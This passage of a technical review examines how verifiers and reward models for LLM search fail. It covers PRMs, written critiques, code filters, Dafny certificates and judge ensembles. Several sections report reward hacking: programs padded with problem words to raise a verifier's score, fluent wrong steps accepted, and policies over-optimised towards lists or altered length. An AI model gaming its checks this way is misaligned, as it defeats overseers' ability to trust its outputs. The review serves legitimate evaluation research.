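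These additions tended to repeat words from the problem, and they raised the verifier's score even though the resulting program could no longer run. With CodeLlama-13B scoring its own programs, the accuracy of iterative correction fell to 10.2%, compared with 39.7% for best-of-5 with the same verifier and 39.4% for a single attempt with no selection. Scoring programs that didn't run as zero, and giving the verifier the results of those that did, raised iterative correction to 42.2%.

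In this experiment, the verifier ranked prose above working code, and selecting repeatedly made the problem much worse than selecting once. But the explanations counted as wrong because of their format, since the task required a program, and some of them may have been sound. The verifier was also a general language model prompted to answer "Yes" or "No", not one trained to judge solutions.

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared beam search guided by perplexity with beam search guided by the Math-Shepherd PRM on 5,975 questions from mathematics, science, medicine and logic. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. Searching for low perplexity is therefore close to searching for fluency alone, since it favours predictable text whether or not it is right. The table shows accuracy in per cent with one path and with four.

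| Generator | Perplexity, 1 path | Perplexity, 4 paths | PRM, 1 path | PRM, 4 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Choosing the more predictable path never helped noticeably, and it may have hurt two of the three generators, Llama and Mistral, though their drops are less than twice their standard errors and could be chance. In 25 cases where a single path gave the right answer and the wider search gave a wrong one, the wrong path consistently had the better perplexity score.

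The PRM improved all three generators, so its scores must contain information about correctness that predictability lacks. This is evidence against the idea that PRMs only measure fluency, as were the results from reward models trained on bare calculations. However, the gains don't show that beam search beats best-of-N, because the comparison was with a single unselected solution, while the wider search sampled up to 16 candidates at every step.

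Dalal and colleagues also derive a limit on the useful number of candidates,

1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²))

where Δ is the true advantage of a right path over a wrong one and σ the standard deviation of the verifier's noise. Beyond this number, they expect a larger pool to do harm. But their model contains exactly one right candidate however large the pool gets, so every added candidate is wrong. If the share of right candidates stays the same, independent noise of this kind doesn't make a larger sample worse, as Gui and colleagues proved. The experiment doesn't test the formula directly either, because it doesn't measure Δ or σ. Four paths was the widest search they ran, and accuracy with the PRM was highest at that width, so any decline must come later.

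All three generators are small by current standards, as are most of those in the other search experiments. A stronger generator proposes valid steps more often, so a search should be less likely to discard all of them. But its remaining mistakes may be subtler and more likely to get past a verifier. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger for today's leading models.

### Right answers reached by flawed reasoning

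Nearly all these experiments count a solution as right if its final answer is right. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, also had people check the reasoning. They use "false positive" in its other sense, to mean a right answer reached through faulty reasoning.

The experiments used Llama and Qwen generators with up to 72 billion parameters and tested best-of-N, weighted voting, a form of beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. Human-checked and automatically checked accuracy both generally rose with more samples, but human-checked accuracy was always lower. More search did not remove the flawed solutions, which were more common on harder problems. The general-purpose Llama models produced more of them than the Qwen models trained for mathematics.

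In one flawed solution, the generator assumed three values of an unknown function without justification but still reached the right answer. In another, it calculated the sum of 1 and the cube roots of 2 and 4 as about 3.32 instead of 3.85. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at detecting such flaws.

Their definition of a flaw also includes leaving out essential steps. One solution by the 70B Llama model gave the right answer to a competition problem without any calculation. That is poor evidence of reasoning, but it isn't a false statement, and a correct but very terse solution could be counted as flawed for the same reason. The human figures therefore partly measure how fully a solution's steps are written out.

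Flawed solutions distorted coverage the most. On AIME problems, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, many more of the extra right answers that coverage counted rested on faulty reasoning. This is expected, since coverage needs only one success, and even 256 random guesses would include the right answer to such a problem 23% of the time. Lucky answers may therefore account for part of repeated sampling's large lead in Yu and colleagues' comparison, although they are less likely with the 32 attempts used there.

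## Tests of step-by-step checking by written critiques, tools and proof checkers

If verifiers fail mainly because they miss errors, closer checking should help. Researchers have made verifiers score every step, write out their reasoning, run calculations as code and send the argument to a formal proof checker.

### Scoring every step

Lightman and colleagues made the best-known case for step labels. They trained an outcome reward model and a PRM from GPT-4 and had each choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The outcome model did slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM clearly beat both, with a lead that grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for voting.

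The two models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, controlled comparison in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label: the large PRM's rating of each step up to the first error, its rating of the whole solution, and an automatic check of the final answer. Step labels worked best at every size of training set. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also beat the answer check, probably because the PRM scored right answers lower when they were reached by bad reasoning. Step labels therefore seem to help both by showing where a solution went wrong and by not rewarding answers that were right by luck.

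The PRM was also more robust to selection. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome model's accuracy fell slightly as the number of solutions to choose from grew, while the PRM's did not.

But a PRM is still a model that judges text. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that PRMs can be gamed in the same way as reward models that score whole answers. One of the errors that fooled Lightman and colleagues' PRM was a single slip in otherwise competent algebra. In the problem, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x additional dogs or if x of Nate's dogs moved to Denali. The solution sets up the right equation and reduces it to 32x − 4x² = 12x. It then subtracts 12x from the left side but leaves it on the right, and ends with x = 2 instead of 5.

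The PRM accepted this step even though its training had focused on such cases. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave their labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly with the current PRM, and they retrained it between ten rounds of labelling. In their small-scale tests, labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on solutions chosen at random.

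Step labels also leave open how to score a step that is true but useless. The labellers could mark such a step "neutral", and early in the project some solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable neutral steps that made little progress. Lightman and colleagues got their best result by counting neutral steps as correct. This is sensible for finding mistakes, but it also means that a step that adds nothing can get a perfect score.

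### Making the verifier write out its checks

An ordinary PRM has to reach its verdict in one pass over the text. A generative verifier can redo the work first. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, combined written reasoning with code. Their verifier checks each step as follows:

1. Write an analysis of the step in words.
2. Write a short program that tests the step.
3. Run the program and read the result.
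4. Answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the step is correct. The probability of "Yes" is the step's score.

The verifier can see its earlier analyses and results when it moves on to the next step.

To train it, Zhao and colleagues had the reasoning model QwQ-32B write critiques of solutions to MATH problems. They kept a solution only if the critique's verdicts agreed with labels from sampled completions. This filter removed about half of the data and left 23,000 examples.

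GenPRM also changed how completions set the labels. Under the older rule, a step counts as correct if any completion from it succeeds. The new rule requires completions from the step to succeed at least 0.8 times as often as completions from just before it. If the fluent pen solution had a 60% chance of success before the rounding and 10% after, the ratio would be 0.17, and the rounding would now count as wrong. The change raised GenPRM's F1 score on ProcessBench from 73.2 to 75.2.

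Zhao and colleagues then trained versions that left out the written analysis, the code or both. The table gives ProcessBench F1 scores when the verifier combines eight critiques.

| What the verifier writes before its verdict | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code, which it runs | 69.6 |
| A written analysis | 78.8 |
| A written analysis and code, which it runs | 80.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the written analysis. When the full version wrote code but didn't run it, its score fell by only 0.6 points. The version that writes nothing was trained on the same data as the full version, so better labels can't explain its 20-point deficit. Some of the deficit arises because the full version combines eight critiques. With a single critique it scores 75.2, still slightly above the 73.5 of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on far more data.

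The improvement came mainly from finding more of the wrong steps, so written critiques do help verifiers catch errors they would otherwise miss. GenPRM rejected almost half the correct steps on PRMBench, which suggests that critiques may also make a verifier too strict. ProcessBench does not vary the style of its solutions, so these scores can't show whether a written critique weakens a preference for fluent prose.

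Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, got a similar result with very few labels. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview to critique solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. They then trained ThinkPRM on these critiques, which contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of those in PRM800K. On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher than a conventional PRM trained from the same starting model on all 712,000 labels.

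One of ThinkPRM's printed critiques shows how the extra writing can help. The solution being checked cuts a small cube from the corner of a block and says that the surface area stays the same. ThinkPRM first questions this claim, then counts three faces removed and three new ones exposed, and accepts the step. A verifier that only recognised the usual form of such an argument would judge the step without counting the faces.

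The training mattered because reasoning models without it were unreliable verifiers. They often tried to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Changing a few words of the instructions could change their scores by 3 to 4 points.

Khalifa and colleagues compared a verifier trained on 65,000 critiques that matched the human labels step by step with one trained on 128,000 critiques selected only for judging the final answer correctly. The verifier trained on the smaller set worked much better for beam search. A critique can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and filtering only on the final verdict keeps such critiques in the training data.

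ThinkPRM also improved searches, although the tests were small. When a 1.5B verifier guided beam search on 100 MATH problems, ThinkPRM beat the conventional PRM by about 5 points, or five problems. In best-of-N selection on 86 graduate-level physics questions, it led by 8 points, or about seven questions, with 32 solutions per question, partly because the conventional PRM had become less accurate as the number of solutions grew. ThinkPRM had trained only on mathematics, so the physics result is encouraging despite the small sample.

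Khalifa and colleagues note that ThinkPRM's scores tend to bunch near 0 and 1. If many solutions score almost exactly 1, best-of-N chooses among them nearly at random, which limits its accuracy just as a verifier that only accepts or rejects would. Averaging several critiques helps, because a step that three of four critiques accept gets a score near 0.75. With four critiques per step, the 1.5B ThinkPRM's beam-search accuracy rose by more than 5 points.

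Once ThinkPRM has labelled a step wrong, it also becomes more likely to reject the steps that follow. This does little harm if the first verdict is right, but a single false negative can lead it to reject the rest of a sound solution.

The other drawback of written critiques is the compute they take. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), in *T1*, measured this for a 1B model on MATH problems. A solution took 574 tokens on average and a written critique 4,431, nearly eight times as many. The tokens used to write and critique eight solutions would have been enough to write about 70 solutions and choose an answer by vote. The ratio is lower when solutions are long, but a search that generates a critique of every candidate at every step will still use most of its compute on checking.

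### What a calculator can and can't check

A program that adds two numbers gets the same result whatever sentence surrounds them. Kang and colleagues use this in T1, which puts a code-based filter in front of a learned verifier. A language model turns the solution's calculations into a program, runs it, and compares the result with what the solution claims. The score of a solution is then

f × r

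where f is 1 if the solution passes the code check and 0 if it fails, and r is the learned verifier's score. However well a solution reads, failing the check reduces its score to zero.

The paper gives the example of adding 321 apples to 237. Suppose a solution fluently but wrongly states that the total is 568. For that step and three real errors from earlier in this discussion, the table shows the calculation a program would run.

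| Claim | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are now 568 apples | 237 + 321 | 558 | Reject |
| x = 2 makes the two pay ratios equal | (16 + 4 × 2) / 12 and (16 + 2) / (12 − 2) | 2 and 1.8 | Reject |
| Cancelling cable saves 42 dollars | 60 − (10 + 0.8 × 10) | 42 | Accept |
| The two bags match with probability 1/6 | 5 / (5 × 6) | 1/6 | Accept |

The calculator catches the slip in the dog-walking problem, which Lightman and colleagues' PRM missed. It accepts the last two claims because their arithmetic is correct, but both are wrong. The cable solution uses a misread price, and the true answer is 34 dollars. The bag solution leaves out half of the favourable cases, and the true answer is 1/3. A program that reruns a solution's calculation also reproduces any misunderstanding behind it.

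In physics, too, a step can pass a symbolic checker and still be wrong. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) gives the example of a step that uses the formula for momentum where the problem calls for kinetic energy, but whose algebra is valid. The paper uses a symbolic checker for the mathematics, then a PRM to judge whether each step that passes uses the right principle. To create flawed steps for training this PRM, GPT-5.2 picks a plausible but wrong principle and a symbolic engine carries out the mathematics correctly, so the PRM can't learn to spot these steps by looking for arithmetic errors.

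With T1's filter, a search over 64 solutions from Llama-3.2 1B solved more MATH problems than a single attempt by Llama-3.1 8B. A 1B generative verifier with the filter also did better than an 8B one without it, and the code added only about 14% to the compute used for the written critique. The filter helped most with algebra, number theory and counting, but it lowered accuracy in geometry and on the hardest problems.

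It probably helps small models most because they are so bad at arithmetic. When Kang and colleagues asked a 1B model to check sums of several three-digit numbers, its accuracy fell sharply as the sums got longer, while a 3B model's held steady. Letting the 1B model write and run code removed most of the difference. (They also prove that a verifier without a tool must store an amount of information that grows with the cube of the largest number. The proof treats every sum as a separate fact to memorise. A model that had learned how to add would need far less.)

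A filter can also discard good solutions, which the learned verifier cannot recover. In the earlier example, 20% of solutions are right and the verifier accepts all of them along with 30% of the wrong ones, so the best-of-N ceiling is 45%. A filter that removes half of those accepted wrong solutions raises the ceiling to 63%. If it also removes a fifth of the right ones, the ceiling still rises, but only to 57%. On problems where the filter rejects right solutions as often as wrong ones, it does not raise the ceiling.

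Such rejections can happen because a language model still has to translate the solution into code, and the solution's wording can affect that translation even though it doesn't affect the calculator. A terse solution may leave out a quantity that the program needs, and a fluent but wrong explanation may lead the model to write a program with the same mistake.

Tools can also help earlier, when developers label the training data. In *GroundedPRM*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) build solutions by tree search and verify each step with an external tool. They combine the tool's results with the outcome of the search and train a generative PRM on these labels. GroundedPRM was trained on 40,000 automatically labelled examples, a tenth of the number used for the best PRM trained on automatic labels. It scored up to 26% higher on ProcessBench in relative terms, which would raise a score of 30 to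 about 38.

Training a PRM on a tool's verdicts should reduce the credit a faulty step gets when the solution still reaches the right answer, because the tool checks the step itself. But the PRM still learns to predict correctness from text, so it could accept a well-written error that the tool would reject.

When a solution itself calls tools, the verifier must also judge whether each call was the right one. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini as a judge of scientific reasoning on four benchmarks. It did nearly as well as their specialised PRM on ordinary steps but much worse on steps that contained a tool call.

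### Errors in long proofs

Proofs are a harder test because they often have no final number for a program to check. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 problems from recent mathematical olympiads. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. The models made the errors themselves, unlike in PRMBench, where the errors were planted.

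Under the strict marking rules, a step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake, or relied on a claim without enough support. The last rule suits competition proofs, but it means a true step can count as wrong for being too terse. A verifier that penalizes unsupported claims would score well here partly for that reason.

Pandit and colleagues report the average of a verifier's accuracy on right steps and on wrong steps, B, and the harmonic mean of the two, F. These are enough to recover the separate accuracies, which are

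B ± √(B(B − F))

The formula does not show which accuracy is for correct steps and which is for incorrect ones. The table treats the higher figure as the accuracy on correct steps because Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct, but this is only a guess for the strongest models.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
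| GPT-5 | 94 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-5-mini | 95 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89 | 22 |

Qwen's 7B PRM rejected about the same share of wrong steps here as on PRMBench (31%). The 72B version did no better, so size was not the problem. Its F1 score for finding the first error fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 here. Most of the models in the table that write out their reasoning caught far more errors than the PRMs, but GPT-4.1 caught fewer, so the quality of a critique depends on the model that writes it.

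Skywork's 7B PRM averaged 38.5% accuracy across right and wrong steps, where guessing would give 50%. At Pandit and colleagues' cut-off, it must have accepted wrong steps more often than right ones. Solutions in this set usually start well and go wrong after a few steps, so a PRM whose scores rise as a solution gets longer would behave this way.

Even a verifier as accurate as GPT-5 would leave a search with many bad proofs. When judging whole solutions, GPT-5 was about 94% accurate on one of the two classes, correct and incorrect proofs, and about 86% accurate on the other. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, or one in 18. At that rate, the ceiling formula limits best-of-N to 28% if the 94% accuracy applies to correct proofs, or 44% if the 86% does.

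### Planted errors in research papers

These models date from 2025, and verifiers have improved quickly since. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tracked this improvement in empirical economics. They catalogued errors that can occur in studies of public policy and measured what share of known errors each verifier found. Verifiers using the first reasoning models, around March 2025, found around 30%. The best models found about 83% by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July 2026.

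The 99% comes from test papers with one planted error each, so the researchers know exactly what the verifier should find. It measures recall, the share of real errors that the verifier reports, and false alarms don't lower it. If a verifier lists ten problems in a paper and one of them is the planted error, its recall is perfect, even if the other nine are imaginary.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott therefore tested precision, the share of reported errors that are real, separately by having an expert judge the findings. For this test they used an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it, so the 99% and the precision result describe different verifiers. High recall is of limited use in a search without high precision, because a verifier that reports errors in every candidate gives no basis for choosing which one to return.

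Recall also fell when a paper contained more than one error. This matters more to someone correcting the paper than to a search that only has to reject it. If a verifier catches each of two errors 80% of the time, independently, it catches at least one 96% of the time.

A rough calculation shows how this progress could affect selection. Suppose 10% of candidates are sound, each of the others contains one error, and the verifier accepts every sound candidate and every flawed one whose error it misses. Best-of-N accuracy can then reach at most 14% if the verifier catches 30% of errors, 40% if it catches 83%, and 92% if it catches 99%. Most of the gain comes from the rise from 83% to 99%.

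The last figure holds only if the verifier catches errors from a search as reliably as planted ones, which is doubtful. A planted error is added to an existing paper, so it may clash with a table, method or conclusion elsewhere in it, and verifiers are fairly good at noticing such clashes. An error made at the start, such as a misread question, can run consistently through everything that follows, so there may be no clash to notice.

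Selection makes the difference larger, because a search favours wrong candidates that fool its verifier, while planted errors are not chosen for their ability to fool it. Among 1,000 wrong candidates, a verifier with 99% recall accepts about ten, which then compete with the sound ones. If the verifier misses 10% of the generator's own errors instead of 1%, the ceiling in the example drops from 92% to 53%. A better test would sample many candidates, keep the wrong ones that the verifier scores highest, and measure recall on those. Lightman and colleagues chose solutions for their labellers in much this way.

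The verdicts' confidence scores were also poorly calibrated. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott conclude that they can't yet show when a paper needs no human review.

### Proof checkers and the wrong statement

A formal proof checker replaces the learned judge in the last stage of checking. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a programmer can add a postcondition that states what must be true of a piece of code's output. Dafny then tries to prove that the code meets this condition for every allowed input. It ignores comments, variable names and explanations, so persuasive writing can't affect the result.

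The checker, though, proves only that the program meets the stated condition. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the condition merely requires the output to be zero or more, Dafny correctly verifies a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

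To see how much real certificates prove, they reproduced an existing method in which a language model writes Dafny code that is translated into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the programs for three sets of coding problems. The last two columns give percentages of the accepted programs.

| Problem set | Accepted by Dafny | With any postcondition | Postcondition refers to a separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|
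| HumanEval | 99.1 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2 | 10.6 | 2.3 |

About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition. For these, Dafny had proved properties such as termination, but not that the program would give the right output. The example in Claude's prompt had no postcondition either, so Claude may have copied its form.

The last column is harder to interpret than the test results. A condition written directly into the program can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, and Vempaty and colleagues say that a missing reference doesn't prove a certificate empty. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 HumanEval programs (99%), but only 1,270 passed an extended set of tests. At least 355 accepted programs, or 22%, were wrong on some input.

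Requiring a proper specification helps but doesn't solve the problem. In the team's own system, VCG, every verified component must have a postcondition that refers to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications are one likely cause, but faults in the translation into Rust or in the tests themselves could also explain some of the failures.

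The requirement also reduces the number of programs that pass. On the second, harder problem set, VCG fully verified only 1,545 of 6,870 attempts. A search that returned only verified programs would therefore often return nothing, even though a program without a complete proof may still be correct.

The Post2Exe method checks a specification by turning its postcondition into a small program and running it on outputs known to be right or wrong. For the list 5, 3, 7, the condition should accept 7 and reject 0, so "zero or more" fails because it accepts both. Vempaty and colleagues applied this check, along with others, to the 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests on the harder set. Only 535 (41%) passed every check, so many programs that worked evidently had flawed specifications.

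A specification can also be too narrow. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark for verified code in the proof language Lean, describes a problem that takes a list and a number k. A language model wrote a precondition requiring k to be smaller than the number of distinct elements in the list, but the problem also allows the two to be equal. A proof under that precondition doesn't cover the equal case, which the user cares about, and checking the proof won't reveal the omission.

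The same can happen in the pen example. "If one pen costs 1.30 dollars, then twelve cost 15.60" is true and has a correct proof, so a proof checker should accept it. The mistake is the assumed price, which doesn't follow from three pens costing 4 dollars. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original question, and if a language model does this, its judgment can again depend on how the text reads. The comparison is still a smaller task than checking a whole solution, since the statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

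## Tests of ensembles and of search that relies less on the verifier

A developer who can't make one verifier reliable can use an ensemble of several and hope that they make different mistakes. Or the developer can keep the same verifier and change the search so that a single bad score does less harm.

### Ways to combine several verifiers

Four rules for combining the verifiers' scores are common:

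- The mean takes their average.
- The minimum takes the lowest score, so one harsh verifier can sink a solution.
- A disagreement penalty takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.
- A weighted vote gives more influence to verifiers that are known or estimated to be more accurate.

Suppose three verifiers score the terse pen solution 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74. They score the fluent one 0.95, 0.95 and 0.44 if the third verifier detects the bad rounding, and 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88 if none of them does. In the table, λ is 1 and the weighted vote counts the third verifier three times.

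| Rule | Terse, correct | Fluent, one verifier sees the error | Fluent, no verifier sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Disagreement penalty | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Weighted vote | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

When one verifier detects the error, every rule except the mean ranks the correct solution first, but no rule helps if all the verifiers miss it. The minimum and the disagreement penalty can also do harm, because a single verifier that gives terse steps low scores is enough to lower a correct solution's score.

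The value of an ensemble therefore depends on whether its members fail on the same solutions. Suppose 20% of all solutions are correct, and each of three verifiers accepts 90% of the correct solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. The table shows what fraction of the accepted solutions is correct if the verifiers err independently, and if they all share a single verdict half the time.

| Solutions must pass | Independent errors | Shared verdict half the time |
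|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 43% | 43% |
| At least two of three | 53% | 48% |
| All three | 87% | 55% |
| All of ten such verifiers | Almost 100% | 51% |

When verifiers sometimes share a verdict, ten do worse than three. Ten verifiers rarely all accept a solution unless they are sharing a verdict, and a shared verdict is no better than one verifier's. Adding more verifiers would bring the figure back towards 43%. A bias towards fluent text common to all the verifiers would produce such shared verdicts.

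### Copies of one reward model

The early tests used copies of one reward model that differed only in random seed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a 7B reward model in place of human judgment to label pairs of responses, and trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. They then ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses per prompt.

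Taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or penalising disagreement among its members showed no over-optimisation. Taking the mean did lead to over-optimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Compared with a typical single model, ensembles raised the final quality score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to 75% with noisy labels.

This setup favours ensembles because random label errors don't bias every copy in the same direction, so combining the copies can cancel much of their effect. The 7B model's scores are also the measure of quality. If that model overrates fluent text, a small model that learns the same bias will look accurate.

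Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference labels and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs ranked a different response first out of 16 more than half the time.

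That variety improved selection. On summaries of Reddit posts, responses chosen by a typical single reward model beat unselected ones 85.3% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure rose to 87.3% for an ensemble of five models that shared one pretraining run, and to 90% for an ensemble of five pretrained separately. Averaging the models' scores usually worked about as well as any other way of combining them. Taking the lowest score worked worse overall, unlike in the experiment by Coste and colleagues.

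Some faults appeared in every member of the ensemble. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to maximise the ensemble's score, about half of the assistant's answers turned into lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for overall quality, but became shorter and lost their numbers when it was for factual accuracy. The members shared a bias towards long text in one task and short text in the other, so the bias came from the task and its data rather than from a general tendency to reward length.

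*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble converges on its members' average reward, including any bias they share. Training the members from different seeds therefore can't remove a preference that they all learn from the training data.

Five full verifiers also take five times as much compute as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces this by using a single network with three output layers, which performed about as well as three separate models in reinforcement learning. Neither version helps when all the copies underrate a terse correct solution.

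### Ensembles of different models

Verifiers trained differently are more likely to make different mistakes. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 reward models and prompted language models in a system called Weaver. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 solutions to each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge.

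| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| First solution | 68.4 |
| Majority vote | 72.2 |
| One leading reward model | 72.7 |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1 |
| Weaver | 87.7 |
| Coverage | 91.9 |

The plain average did worse than a vote that used no verifier. It gave its ten models equal weight, although they varied in quality. Weaver also had more verifiers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver's weights beat a plain average by 2.4 to 10.1 points.

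Weaver turns each score into a verdict, discards the least useful verifiers and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. As in the ceiling formula, p is the share of right solutions, and t and a are a verifier's true and false positive rates. If two verifiers err independently, the share of solutions that both accept exceeds the product of their separate acceptance rates by

p(1 − p)(t₁ − a₁)(t₂ − a₂)

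Labels for 1% of the questions supply p, and the agreement between pairs of verifiers then reveals how good each one is.

This method can overestimate verifiers that make the same mistakes. Suppose verifiers A, B and C all have t − a = 0.6, as in the three-verifier example, but B copies A's verdict half the time. Solving the three pairwise equations then gives 0.97 for A and B and 0.37 for C. If A and B agree because both favor fluent text, the method gives the least weight to C, the one verifier that doesn't. Weaver's large gains suggest that its 33 verifiers differed enough for the estimates to be useful.

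Running all the verifiers took about 35 exaFLOPs (35 billion billion operations) per question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined scores. It kept about 98% of the ensemble's accuracy and cut verification compute by 99.97%, but a model trained this way should also copy any bias left in the ensemble.

In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) used prompts to create varied verifiers. They wrote 20 prompts for Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, each asking the model to check one aspect of a solution, such as its logic or units, in a particular way. For each subject, they kept the set of prompts that worked best on separate validation questions. The search returns the solution with the most approvals.

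On 300 MATH problems with 16 solutions each, this method averaged 62.1% over eight generators, against 59.0% for a majority vote and 59.6% for a trained reward model. With GPT-4o, the strongest generator, it scored 76.3%, lower than both. Its lead over them was larger with 256 solutions from Gemini-1.5-Flash, where it reached 69% and they levelled off at about 61%.

Much of the gain may come from querying the verifier repeatedly rather than from varying the prompts. When Lifshitz and colleagues used only the best prompt, with the same number of queries, average accuracy fell by only about 1.2 points on MMLU-Pro, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 1.5 on graduate-level science questions. Repeated queries average out a verifier's random errors but don't remove its fixed preferences.

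A narrow check can also approve a solution for the wrong reason. One verifier, told to check unit conversions, accepted a wrong solution because it contained no units. Narrow checks might likewise approve the empty sentence that got a perfect score from Qwen's PRM. The method also takes a lot of compute, since every solution needs a query to every verifier. When compute was limited, it did worse than voting, which could use the same compute on more solutions.

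### How often language models make the same mistakes

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among language models that judged which of two responses was better. They summarise a panel of n judges by its effective number,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much from one sample to another. The table is for 400 pairs from RewardBench.

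| Panel | Judges | Accuracy of one judge (%) | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0 |
| All of the above | 11 | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

The three leading judges in the second row all made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. In the three-verifier example, the error correlation equals the fraction of the time that the verifiers return a shared verdict. If these correlations applied to that example, requiring all three verifiers to agree would give about 70% accuracy with the small models' correlation of 0.20 and 53% with the leading models' 0.56, compared with 87% if errors were independent.

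A high effective number doesn't guarantee an accurate panel. The mixed panel had an effective number nearly three times that of the three leading judges but was slightly less accurate, because its weaker members made more mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found even less independence. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. On the main set of 1,000 items, the nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94% for the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

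Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench. Asking the judges to reason in writing raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Written critiques can therefore make each verifier more accurate, as they did on ProcessBench, while increasing the errors a group of verifiers shares.

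Verifiers from different companies can still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, and also between models that are individually accurate. By 2026 the effect of accuracy seems to have overtaken the effect of sharing a developer. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers and 0.40 between Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies.

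Kohli also tried weighting the judges, but the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weighting works well for discarding poor verifiers but badly for separating good ones that make the same mistakes. Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates, from 28% to 36%, so there was little to gain by favouring some over others. This is consistent with Weaver's results, because the success rates of Weaver's verifiers differed by up to 37.5 points.

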